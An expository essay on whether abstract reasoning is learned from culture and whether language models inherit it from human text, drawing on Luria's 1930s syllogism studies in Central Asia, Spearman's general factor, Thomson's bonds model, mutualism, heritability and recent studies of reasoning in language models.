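# Is abstract reasoning learned from culture, and do language models inherit it from text?

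## Abstract reasoning and where it might come from

Abstract reasoning is drawing conclusions from the form of a problem, regardless of its subject or whether its premises are familiar. Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether people acquire it from their culture, mainly through school and writing, or whether schooling only brings out an ability they already have. Large language models, which are programs trained on enormous collections of human text, can now solve many reasoning problems, and researchers have begun to ask whether the models inherit abstract reasoning from that text.

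In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria gave villagers in Central Asia a problem that illustrates the debate over whether abstract reasoning is learned from culture. He told them that every bear is white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour its bears are. The problem is a syllogism, in which a conclusion necessarily follows from two statements, called premises. In Luria's account in *Cultural Differences in Thinking*, one villager would not draw the conclusion. He said he had seen a black bear and no others, and added, "We always speak only of what we see." A young Uzbek who was listening did draw the conclusion, saying, "From your words it means that bears there are white."

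The first man was not reasoning badly. He applied a consistent standard of evidence: he would have believed a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear and told others about it. But he answered from what he knew of the world when the question required him to set that knowledge aside, a habit psychologists call empirical bias. The young Uzbek took the premises as given and worked out what they imply. His answer depends only on the form of the argument, so he would have reasoned the same way about imaginary animals.

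The bear problem is also a decontextualised task, one whose materials and rules are arbitrary and serve no practical purpose for the person doing it. Schools and psychologists set many such tasks. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, describe a typical one, in which children sort cards by colour and then sort them again by shape, only because an adult asks. *Principles for Adapting Assessments of Executive Function across Cultural Contexts* distinguishes two ways such a task can differ from daily life. It may use abstract symbols instead of real objects, and it may lack the structure and meaning of the everyday version. A child who cannot repeat a random string of digits may have no trouble remembering a parent's instructions. Someone who fails a decontextualised task may therefore lack the reasoning, or may see no point in using it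 on this material.

### What culture might contribute

"Cultural scaffolding" is the usual name for the idea that practices, tools and institutions people learn from one another may shape or support a mental skill. The phrase covers at least three claims of very different strength.

The weakest version of the claim that abstract reasoning comes from culture is that culture determines when people use an ability they already have. On this view, an unschooled villager who doesn't reason from a syllogism's premises could do so, but nothing in his life has taught him that a stranger's riddle calls for it. If so, a one-line hint should close the gap, and there is good evidence that it does for syllogisms. *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* tested two groups of adults, one illiterate and unschooled, the other with limited schooling. With a minimal prompt, both groups showed an empirical bias,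 relying on their own experience instead of the premises. When told to think of the premises as belonging to a distant planet, both reasoned accurately and justified their conclusions from the premises. A hint that short cannot have taught them logic, but the study leaves open where the ability came from, since every adult in it had grown up with a language and presumably with stories about things that never happened.

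A stronger claim is that culture trains the ability to reason abstractly. Everyone would have some of this ability without school, but people who practise would have more. If so, a hint should do little to close the gap between people with more and less practice, and the gap should narrow over months or years, depending on how much the less practised group practises. *Principles for Adapting Assessments* leans towards this view, saying that children become skilled at handling abstract concepts through experience, most of which they get at school.

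The strongest claim is that abstract reasoning would not exist without parts that culture supplies. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) attributes such a view to the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, whose "cognitive gadgets" hypothesis treats many reasoning procedures as software that people acquire from their culture. If this view is right, neither hints nor effort should make up for a missing cultural tool. Number words are the usual candidate for such a tool. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) point out that very few people, if any, could invent words for exact quantities, though children learn them readily. They also note that people without such words struggle to represent exact numbers, even when everyone around them counts.

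*Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reviews studies with more mixed results. Speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language with no exact number words, succeeded at several exact-number tasks but had trouble when the sets were larger or they had to rely on memory. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, how high people could count limited how well they matched quantities, even when the task required no words. Yet Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, which lack words for high exact numbers, did as well as English-speaking children in Melbourne. They used spatial strategies where the Melbourne children used language. So a tool can help greatly even if others would also work, and anyone who claims that an ability requires a particular tool has to rule out substitutes.

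The right answer may also differ from task to task. Kroupin and colleagues place syllogisms at one end of a range, where a little training or rewording removes the differences in performance. At the other end they place the backward span task, in which a child hears a list of words and repeats it in reverse. Most children without good schooling did not manage this, even after the experimenters explained it up to four times with examples, so a one-line hint would not have been enough. It remains unclear whether these children lacked years of practice or a component of the ability itself, because school provides both. In a later response to critics, *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum* (2026), Kroupin, Davis and colleagues accept that executive function, the mental control that such tasks measure, can be both universal and culturally specific.

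### The case for a general ability

A rival account starts from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that the British psychologist Charles Spearman summarised in 1904 as a single general factor, or g. The account attributes this pattern to a general ability and holds that differences in it between people are partly heritable and hard to change. It holds that school adds knowledge and makes people comfortable with tests, which affects how they show the ability but has little effect on the ability itself. This would explain why a person's vocabulary predicts their success with patterns of shapes, which is not obviously explained by a list of separately learned skills. Kroupin and colleagues, who favour a cultural explanation of their own results, grant that scores on executive-function tasks correlate with one another and are highly heritable,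 at least in some Western populations.

They reply that heritability and cultural origin are separate matters. A genetic disease can stop a cellist from playing, but Bach concertos are still a product of culture. Heritability is the share of variation in a trait within one population that is associated with genetic differences. If all children attend similar schools, much of the remaining variation in their reading may well be genetic, even though none of them would read if nobody had invented writing.

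The claim that an ability is general is also separate from the claim that it is fixed, although people who argue about g often assert or deny them together. A general ability could still be open to change. If school trained one habit of mind that helps with many different tests, scores on those tests would rise and fall together, and culture would have produced the common factor. An ability could also be narrow and hard to change, as an adult's accent is. Correlations among tests therefore support the claim that an ability is general, but they provide little evidence about whether it is fixed. The relevant evidence for that is what happens to people when their schooling changes.

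Psychologists commonly divide general ability into fluid and crystallised ability. Fluid ability is solving new problems without special knowledge, such as finding the missing piece in a grid of shapes that change by some rule. Crystallised ability is using what one has learned, such as vocabulary. Abstract reasoning belongs with fluid ability. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) describes it as extracting patterns and rules from limited information and applying them in new contexts, and calls reasoning about abstract relations central to fluid intelligence. The rival to the cultural account holds that fluid ability is innate and that school uses it to build crystallised ability. But the grid puzzle is also removed from everyday context, so experience with such tasks at school might raise fluid scores too.

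Language may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Lupyan and colleagues cite findings that adults who lose language after a stroke also do worse at supposedly nonverbal fluid reasoning. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues conclude from brain imaging that thought is independent of language, because the regions that respond to sentences do not respond during nonverbal tasks such as arithmetic. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language could help build an ability that later works without it.

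### How language models learn

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. Pretraining sets those numbers by giving the network a stretch of text, having it predict the next piece, comparing the prediction with the actual next piece, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, uses the example of a quick brown fox that jumps over the lazy something, where the network should learn to expect "dog". Repeating this over trillions of pieces of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage. Nobody gives it rules of grammar or logic. Learning that "morning" often follows "Good" takes little more than counting, but predicting the last line of an argument is easier for a network that has learned how arguments go. Still, a network might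 complete "precious metals do not rust, gold is a precious metal, so gold does not" either because it has learned the form of a syllogism or because it has seen many statements that gold does not rust. Unfamiliar premises help distinguish these explanations, which is why Luria asked villagers about bears in a place they had never been.

In reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pretraining, the model writes whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the network to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in which tens of thousands of human workers rate the answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces them with an automatic check, such as comparing a final number with the known solution or running a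 piece of code. This makes a large difference to where reasoning can come from, because pretraining rewards a model for matching what somebody wrote, while RLVR rewards it for being right. The model can therefore earn the reward with a line of reasoning that no person ever wrote down, provided that it happens to produce that reasoning in the first place.

### The inheritance view and its predictions

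The inheritance view holds that language models reason because human text records culturally developed ways of reasoning. Lupyan and colleagues come closest to stating it in full. They argue that a vocabulary is a stock of abstractions that many minds worked out over generations, and that a network that must predict language well recovers those abstractions and much of the structure of the world behind them. They think human intelligence depends on the same collective work. Rothschild reaches a similar conclusion about machines by comparing kinds of AI, and finds that only systems with extensive training in language reason well across many subjects. He attributes this to compression, because text leaves out most of the detail that makes prediction hopeless. *War and Peace*, for example, takes up about three megabytes, roughly as much as thirty seconds of poor-quality video. He leaves open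 how far language shapes human thought. Farrell and colleagues draw the more deflationary conclusion that models are a cultural technology, like print or markets, that lets people use what others know. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* builds on that argument and calls it a category error to see such models as self-motivated agents in the making.

Lupyan and Rothschild attribute abstract reasoning mostly to language itself. Luria's villagers are hard to explain on that view, because they had spoken a language all their lives and still declined to reason from his premises. If models inherit their readiness to reason this way, they more likely inherit it from the written practices of arguing, proving, classifying, calculating and explaining, which people learn largely at school, than from language as a whole. Given the distant-planet result, though, spoken language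 might be enough for the ability, and written practices might supply only the habit of using it unprompted.

If language models inherit abstract reasoning from text, how well they reason should depend on which texts they were trained on. A network trained on many proofs, worked sums and explanations should reason better than one of the same design, trained for the same amount, that saw few of them. The advantage should carry over to subjects absent from both networks' training data. Lupyan and colleagues make a broader prediction, that systems trained without any language would struggle with analogies and other reasoning about relations. Evidence that a network can learn to reason just as well from data with no human author would count against the inheritance view.

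Models should also make the same kinds of mistakes as people, since text records people's mistakes and shortcuts along with their methods. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with one word or phrase missing. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, but people and models often answered that it gets warmer. People averaged 71 per cent correct. The model whose errors best matched theirs, the mid-sized gemma-4-12b, tended to do badly on the same categories of problem (a correlation of 0.89). When the researchers disturbed different parts of the models' networks, they found that the match with people depended mainly on parts that respond to a scenario's content, and much less on parts that respond to its structure.

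The inheritance view predicts these shared errors, but similar mechanisms in models and people could also produce them without inheritance. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models develop internal mechanisms that resemble symbols but still carry traces of the specific words in a problem, and suggests that human brains may process symbols in a similarly approximate way. The strongest models in Studdiford and Lupyan's comparison, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90 and 87 per cent, well above people, and their answers matched human ones less closely. Perhaps later training had moved them away from human habits, but they also made few errors to compare with people's.

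Finally, reasoning learned from text should fail where the text gives no example. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, writes that a model draws on the "cultural intelligence" in its data and may fail when the data lack the cognitive tool a problem needs or do not show the steps for using it.

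It is hard to tell when a model has reached the limit of what its texts taught it, for much the same reason that the villager's refusal was hard to interpret. In *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025) gave Llama 2, a small model from 2023, a puzzle about which objects switch on a light. It scored 26 per cent, where guessing would give 33. They then retrained only the layer that converts the input into numbers, and the model got nearly perfect scores. This suggests that the model already had the ability, but only weakly, because the retraining used thousands of examples. A further test, on pattern puzzles, gives more reason for doubt. Practice on one type of puzzle helped the model learn related types from fewer examples, but it helped almost as much when the researchers had shuffled the practice answers at random, so most of the benefit came from familiarity with the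 symbols. To show that a model has reached the limit of what its texts taught it, an experimenter has to help it with an unfamiliar format first, and then check that the help did not teach it the answer.

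## From 1904: the general factor of intelligence

Charles Spearman based his case for a general ability on data from a few dozen English schoolchildren. He wanted to know whether simple abilities, such as telling two musical notes apart, were related to intelligence. He tested the twenty-four oldest children of a village school in Berkshire one at a time in his own house. He asked which of two notes was higher, which of two grey cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier, then compared the results with ratings of the children's cleverness in school and common sense outside it. He had better data from a preparatory school for boys: examination results in four subjects, a pitch test and a ranking for musical talent.

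He measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when a high place in one goes with a low place in the other. He reported these correlations for the preparatory school:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
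| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. Spearman was more impressed that the figures also shrink fairly steadily towards the right and the bottom of the table. If one common ability lies behind all six rankings, and each ranking depends on it to its own degree, then the correlation between any two rankings is the product of their two degrees. Each figure in the Classics row should therefore be the same multiple of the corresponding figure in the maths row. The multiple is 1.24 for French and music and 1.22 for English, but 1.47 for pitch.

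Spearman then argued that poor measurement made the relationship look weaker than it was. In the village school, the sensory tests correlated 0.38 on average with the ratings of intelligence. The ratings correlated only 0.55 with one another, and the sensory tests only 0.25. He divided 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 and got almost exactly 1. He concluded that the common element in the sensory tests was the same as the common element in the ratings. The formula is sound, and he checked it by having a man and a woman shoot at the same numbered bands on a target. But the result depends heavily on the 0.25, which came from twenty-four children. If it had been 0.35, the result would have been 0.87.

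Spearman called what he had found a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and declined to say what it was. But he thought it was innate, and he treated the effects of teaching as something to remove from the data. Boys who took music lessons could typically hear a difference of 2.3 vibrations a second, while the others needed 5, so he left the boys without lessons out of the pitch comparison. At Columbia University, the correlations between subjects were smaller and less orderly, which he attributed to students concentrating on the subjects they had chosen. If he was right, the pattern was clearest where everyone had followed the same curriculum.

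Much larger collections of data have since confirmed the positive correlations. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), the American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and arranged the results in three levels, with many narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones such as fluid reasoning, memory and speed in the middle, and the general factor, g, at the top. The middle level corrected the simplest version of Spearman's theory, in which tests share only g. *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021) reports that g usually accounts for between a quarter and a half of the variation in test scores.

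### Extracting a factor

A small example shows where such percentages come from. Suppose every pair of four tests correlates 0.5, and each test's scores are rescaled to have a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The first step is to find the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Since the tests are interchangeable, each gets a weight of one half.

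The sum of the four scores has a variance of 10, made up of four variances of 1 and twelve covariances of 0.5. Halving the sum divides its variance by four, which gives 2.5, the first eigenvalue of the table. The four tests have a total variance of 4, so the halved sum captures 2.5/4, or 62.5 per cent, of the total. The other three eigenvalues are 0.5 each.

That method, principal component analysis, summarises everything in the scores, including whatever is peculiar to each test. Factor analysis instead assumes that each score is the sum of a common part and a separate part. A test's loading is the degree to which it depends on the common factor. If every test has the same loading, the correlation between any two tests is that loading squared. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives a loading of about 0.71, and the common factor accounts for 50 per cent of the variance, compared with 62.5 per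 cent for the first principal component. The gap was similar in real data from seven tests that de la Fuente and colleagues analysed, where the first component accounted for 35.8 per cent of the variance and the common factor for 26.5 per cent.

The calculation works on any table of positive correlations, and researchers have recently applied it to language models. It does not show what produced the correlations.

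### Many abilities, one factor

By 1914, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had realised that the data did not require a general factor, and he invented a model without one (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009, *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*). In his model, the mind contains many small independent elements, which he called bonds, and people differ on each of them. If there are 1,000 bonds and every test draws on a random 500, any two tests have about 250 in common, and their correlation is 250/500, or 0.5.

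Four such tests would give exactly the table in the example, with the same eigenvalue and loadings of 0.71, even though no single ability produces the correlations. With ten tests, the correlations would still be 0.5, even though only about one of the thousand elements would be involved in all ten.

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises three objections to sampling theory from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two well-known defenders of g. First, some very narrow tests load highly on g, though they should draw on few elements. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests with no obvious similarity correlate strongly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one skill and spares the rest, which is odd if skills share many parts. These objections count against purely random sampling,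 but a version in which elements come in clusters could probably answer some of them.

Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, found that statistics alone cannot distinguish Thomson's model from Spearman's, although the two imply very different things about the brain. Some defenders of Spearman think the models differ less than they seem to. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson only restated Spearman's ideas from another starting point. Thomson's contemporary Cyril Burt compared the two models to a bushel of wheat, which is still a bushel if someone counts the grains. Treating the models as equivalent is reasonable for predicting scores, but the difference matters more for changing them, because a single ability might respond to a single kind of training, whereas a thousand independent elements would have to improve separately.

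### Mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as a child grows up. They compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with clean water also have more fish and more plants, a biologist need not suppose that every lake has some general quality. Clean water may help the plants, the plants may shelter the fish, and so on. In the same way, a better memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies let the child use memory more efficiently. They call this mutualism and describe it with an equation from ecology:

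dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ(Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ)/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one mental process, aᵢ is its growth rate, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much process j helps it. The first part describes growth that slows near a limit, and the second adds help from the other processes. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each process ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

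They simulated 1,000 people with sixteen processes each. The limits averaged 3, and a person with a high limit for one process was no more likely to have a high limit for another. Every process helped every other with a strength of 0.05. An average process then settles at 12, with 3 from its own limit and 9 from the other fifteen processes. The final levels correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. When they made the help stronger within four groups of processes and weaker between them, they got group factors with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's levels.

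This shows that g could arise without a common cause, but not that it does, because the researchers chose the strengths themselves. In the equation, raising one process's limit by 1 raises that process's final level by about 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by about 0.19. A school that improved one skill would then improve the rest a little. But mutualism is not in itself a cultural theory, because van der Maas and colleagues think of the limits mainly as biological, such as the speed of nerve cells.

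Direct evidence that abilities strengthen each other is hard to get because it requires following the same children for years. Ren and colleagues tested 160 elementary-school children in China three times and concluded that fluid ability and associative learning, the ability to form connections between pieces of information, strengthened each other over time. A reanalysis, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026), found that the data were insufficient to tell whether they did.

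### Process overlap and the defence of g

In their 2016 process overlap theory, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway kept Thomson's idea of overlapping parts but identified some of the parts. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, explain that a test question needs both specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, and processes of executive attention, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions. No single process is needed for every question, but the attention processes are used in far more tests than the specific ones, which makes all tests correlate. The specific processes create the broad abilities in Carroll's middle level.

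The theory also treats attention as a bottleneck. Suppose a puzzle needs attention and spatial skill, and a person has a 0.6 chance of meeting the attention demand and a 0.9 chance of meeting the spatial one. The theory multiplies these to give a 0.54 chance of solving the puzzle. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 0.6. On this account, g is a consequence of how people perform on tests, not a cause of it. Kovacs and Conway, in *What Is IQ?* (2019), therefore redefine IQ as an index of specific abilities. Such an index can be useful without being a cause, just as a price index helps people follow the economy but doesn't make prices rise.

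Deary, Cox and Ritchie (2016), in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, objected mainly that the explanation is nearly circular. Tests of working memory and executive function correlate so highly with tests of reasoning that they may measure nearly the same thing, in which case executive attention is just another name for g. They preferred to look for causes in the brain. The general health of the brain's connecting fibres accounts for about 10 per cent of the variance in g, and adding other brain measures raises this to about 20 per cent in older people.

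Their own position is closer to Kovacs and Conway's than the tone of the exchange suggests. They think many separate biological influences may combine to form g, which then affects performance on all kinds of tests. They also accept that neither statistics nor biology can yet show whether Spearman or Thomson was right. Conway and colleagues admit that the theory does not specify exactly which attention processes matter or how they are related. Until someone measures those processes independently of the tests they are supposed to explain, the complaint about circularity will be hard to answer.

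Both sides have difficulty explaining the results of vocabulary tests. Knowing what a word means takes little effort or attention, yet these tests often have higher loadings on g than reasoning puzzles do. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than “just 1 g”?*, try to solve this by proposing two general factors, one that causes performance and is tied to fluid ability, and one that only summarises performance and is tied to crystallised ability. Their evidence includes four large genetic data sets, but they describe the second factor in those data as weak. A simpler possibility is that vocabulary scores are a more stable measure of a person because they reflect years of learning, while puzzle scores reflect a few minutes of thought.

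### Averages and differences

These theories all explain why some people do better than others across many tests, but fitting the correlations isn't enough to explain why people can do the tests at all. If every boy in Spearman's preparatory school were given ten extra marks in French, the average would rise by ten and each boy's distance from the average would stay the same. A correlation depends only on those distances, so every figure in the table would stay the same too.

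A school could therefore create an ability in all its pupils equally, and the correlations would not show it. So g cannot settle whether abstract reasoning comes from culture. It describes differences among people who have already reached some level, however they got there. For example, Spearman found that a boy's place in the school correlated 0.76 with his age, because older boys had learned more, and he adjusted the lists to remove the effect of age. That was sensible for his purpose, but it also removed much of the effect of the extra years of growth and teaching.

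Recent studies of children suggest that a strong general factor among children is a poor guide to how any one child's abilities grow. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) compared differences between children with changes within each child in four Greek-speaking groups. In one group, children who were 6 to 11 at the start took nine tasks in each of three years. The pattern of correlations between tasks was very stable, but the children who improved most broadly in the first year were not the same ones who did so in the second. In another group, 5-to-7-year-olds had thirty sessions of attention training. Their abilities were much less correlated within a child over time than across children. Two of the four studies relied partly on simulated later measurements, but these two results come from real repeated tests.

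### Genes and heritability

Twin studies find that g is substantially heritable, but schooling can still affect a highly heritable trait, because heritability depends on how much people's circumstances differ. Suppose that in some country genetic differences contribute 50 units of variance to reading scores and unequal schooling contributes another 50. Heritability, the genetic share of the total, is then 0.5. If the government makes the schools much more alike and the contribution of schooling falls to 10, heritability rises to 50/60, or 0.83, although nobody's genes have changed and children need teaching as much as before.

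A heritable trait can also rise across a whole population. Height is highly heritable, but average height increased in many countries during the twentieth century. If better food adds five centimetres to everyone, the variance stays the same and so does the heritability. High heritability suggests that ordinary differences between homes and schools in the society studied have limited effects on how people rank. It gives little idea of what would happen under conditions outside that range, such as having no schools.

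Vocabulary is learned, but Sarraf and colleagues report that tests that depend heavily on learned knowledge tend to have higher heritability than tests that depend on it less. The psychologist Kees-Jan Kan suggested that this may be because genes and environments are correlated. A child who finds reading slightly easier may read more, learn more words and get more encouragement, so that a small genetic difference grows into a large difference in knowledge.

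Genetic studies now examine DNA directly as well as comparing twins. De la Fuente and colleagues used UK Biobank, a large health study of British adults, where between 11,263 and 331,679 people took each of seven tests. For each pair of tests, they estimated how far the same common DNA variants were associated with higher scores on both. These genetic correlations averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the correlations between the scores themselves. On average, a single genetic factor accounted for 58.4 per cent of the genetic variance in the tests. The share was 95 per cent for a trail-making test of executive function and 9 per cent for reaction time. They also found thirty places in the genome associated with the general factor.

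This is good evidence that g is more than a product of how psychologists write tests, since the overlap appears in people's DNA too. It does not show that g is one thing in the brain, because if the mind works by mutualism, a variant that improved one process would end up improving the others and look just like a variant for general ability. Some of the effect may also pass through school. Earlier studies of other people linked eighteen of the thirty places to mental tests or related traits, and for sixteen of those the traits included measures such as how far people went in education. A follow-up, *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025), found that the genetic link between test scores and educational attainment does not run through the general factor alone.

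### Looking outside the West

If g came from Western schooling or tests, it should be weak or absent elsewhere. For *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) found 97 samples, totalling 52,340 people, in existing data from non-Western, nonindustrialised countries. They chose two methods for deciding how many factors each sample contained and registered the plan in advance. Warne explains in his notes on Hypothes.is (2019) that they did this so nobody could accuse them of adjusting the plan to get the answer they wanted. When a sample produced several factors, they analysed the correlations among those factors to see whether they shared a general factor.

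The first step of the analysis produced a single factor in 71 of the 97 samples (73 per cent), and the second step produced one general factor in another 23, for a total of 94. The first factor explained 45.9 per cent of the variance on average, about as much as in Western samples. Some of the data came from researchers who doubted that g existed in these populations, but most of their samples also produced it. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, a separate study of 217 adults in Ecuador, found that all 55 correlations among eleven tests were positive.

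The individual samples are less impressive than the total. Half of them had 170 people or fewer, according to Warne's notes. The sample with the strongest factor, which explained 86.3 per cent of the variance, took only four tests. Three of those were written verbal tests, so strongly correlated scores are not surprising.

A bigger difficulty is that people in non-Western countries also go to school. Nearly two thirds of the samples were mostly or entirely people under eighteen, many of whom were probably pupils. The count of 94 out of 97 does not separate people with schooling from those without, so it cannot show what g looks like in unschooled people.

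Finding g among unschooled people would not be surprising, since *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (2024) reports something similar in birds. But it would only mean that people who did better on one task tended to do better on others. The correlations among their other scores could be the same whether they all solved the syllogism about white bears or all refused it. Warne and Burningham warn that their study gives no information about the relative level of ability in different societies. Comparing levels would first require evidence that a test works the same way for each group, which is in doubt when some test-takers have never sat an exam.

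## From 1931: logic problems without schooling

When Luria and his colleagues travelled to villages in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in 1931 and 1932, they took no standard tests, because Luria did not want to give exams to people who had never taken one. They talked with villagers in Uzbek, in tea houses or around the evening campfire, and only gradually brought up their problems, which resembled riddles the villagers knew. An assistant took notes nearby. Two or three people often worked on a problem together and argued about it, and even a brief session took half a day.

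Luria's collaborator, Lev Vygotsky, had helped plan the expeditions but was too ill with tuberculosis to go. The two men believed that higher forms of thinking, such as logical argument, depend on tools and signs that earlier generations made, above all language. If so, people should think differently when their society changes, and few societies were changing faster than this one. The Soviet state was turning private farms into collective ones, opening schools in villages where almost nobody could read, and running short courses for adults. Luria (1974), in *Cognitive Development*, described oppressed people gaining their freedom overnight. But the American psychologist Michael Cole, who had worked in Luria's laboratory, refers to "the trauma of massive collectivization" in *Cross-Cultural Research in the Sociohistorical Tradition* (1988).

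In *The Making of Mind*, Luria lists five groups. Two had little contact with the new order: illiterate women in remote villages, whom only female interviewers could visit, and illiterate peasants who still farmed for themselves. The other three were women on short courses for kindergarten teachers; barely literate officials and young activists on collective farms; and women who had studied for two or three years at a teacher-training school.

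### Hammers, logs and cotton

In one task, Luria's team showed people four pictures and asked which ones belonged together. Rakmat, an illiterate peasant of thirty, looked at a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and said that all four did. The interviewer told him that another man had left out the log. Rakmat replied that the man probably had plenty of firewood. He agreed that one word could cover three wheels but not a pair of pliers, and that a bird was not a weapon, but he still refused to separate the pliers from the wheels or the bird from the weapons. So he could see the categories but thought them irrelevant, since a saw is no use without wood.

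Khan (2014), in *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes*, reproduces Luria's counts for this kind of task:

| Group | People | Grouped by practical use | Mixed the two | Grouped by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate peasants | 26 | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Semi-literate collective-farm officials | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Young people with one or two years of school | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

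Luria used two kinds of syllogism. Some applied a familiar principle to a new place. One told people that cotton needs a hot, dry climate and that England has a cold, damp one, then asked whether English farmers could grow it. Others, such as the one about the white bears, had premises that nobody in the village could have checked. Luria asked people to repeat each problem before they answered, in case they had forgotten part of it. Many could not repeat it as a connected argument. One man turned "precious metals do not rust" into a question about whether they rust.

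Of fifteen illiterate peasants, nine solved the familiar kind of problem at once, and the other six solved it when the interviewer asked what followed from his words. Only two solved the unfamiliar kind at once. Four more solved it after the same prompt, and nine never did. Fifteen young collective-farm activists who had taken short courses solved every problem of both kinds.

Luria gave three reasons for the failures. The peasants distrusted premises they had not learned from experience. They treated "all bears are white" as a remark about some particular bears, not as a universal claim. As a result, they took the problem as three unrelated sentences. He thought they reasoned very well about matters that directly concerned them, but concluded that they had not learned to use syllogisms to make inferences.

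Empirical bias appeared in arithmetic too. The team asked, for example, how long a cyclist would take to reach a village if a man on foot needed three hours and the cyclist went three times as fast. Some villagers told the interviewer to ask someone who owned a bicycle. When a problem matched what people knew, twelve of sixteen peasants solved it at once, and all sixteen did when the interviewer put it in concrete terms, such as money or pieces of bread. When a problem conflicted with what they knew, only three solved it, and concrete terms raised that to four. The peasants could calculate, but they would not, or could not, do so from figures they believed to be wrong.

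### What else could explain the difference

Luria's groups were small, but chance would almost never produce a gap as wide as that between two out of fifteen and fifteen out of fifteen. The small numbers are a bigger problem for his general descriptions. He writes that many uneducated people, especially women, refused to sort coloured wool because every strand was different. The table in Khan shows that two of the eleven village women (18.2 per cent) refused, while six sorted the wool by basic colours, as almost everyone in the other groups did.

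A more serious problem is that the groups differed in much more than schooling. The young activists had taken courses, but they also planned harvests, divided up work and dealt with people from outside the village. They were probably not typical villagers to begin with, since someone had chosen them for these jobs or they had volunteered. Luria expected both schooling and collective work to change how people thought, so he had little reason to separate their effects.

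One of his results suggests that schooling was not the only influence. He asked people to name simple figures, which they could call by geometric names such as "circle" and "triangle" or by the names of objects such as "plate" and "tent". The village women never used geometric names. Women on the kindergarten courses used them 14.7 per cent of the time and farm officials 41.0 per cent, although neither group had much schooling. The difference may have come from running a farm, or from the officials being men. The women at the teacher-training school used geometric names 84.8 per cent of the time, so schooling may well have mattered too.

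The villagers also had reason to be careful with strangers. However friendly the talk in the tea house, the visitors had come from Moscow while the state was taking control of the land. The man who would not say what colour the bears were compared the problem to the difference between "our tsar" and "yours", which is a natural remark to make to an outsider. The German psychologist Kurt Koffka, who joined the second expedition, thought that suspicion affected the results of a different task, on visual illusions. According to Cole, Koffka believed that villagers saw the illusions as other people do, but became suspicious and described the drawings differently when they thought someone was testing their mental ability.

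Politics also delayed publication. In 1934, critics in Moscow accused Luria and Vygotsky of insulting the people building socialism in Central Asia, and Luria did not publish a full account until 1974, working from his old notes. Counihan (2008), in *Looking for logic in all the wrong places*, points out that Luria never explains exactly how he decided that someone had solved a problem.

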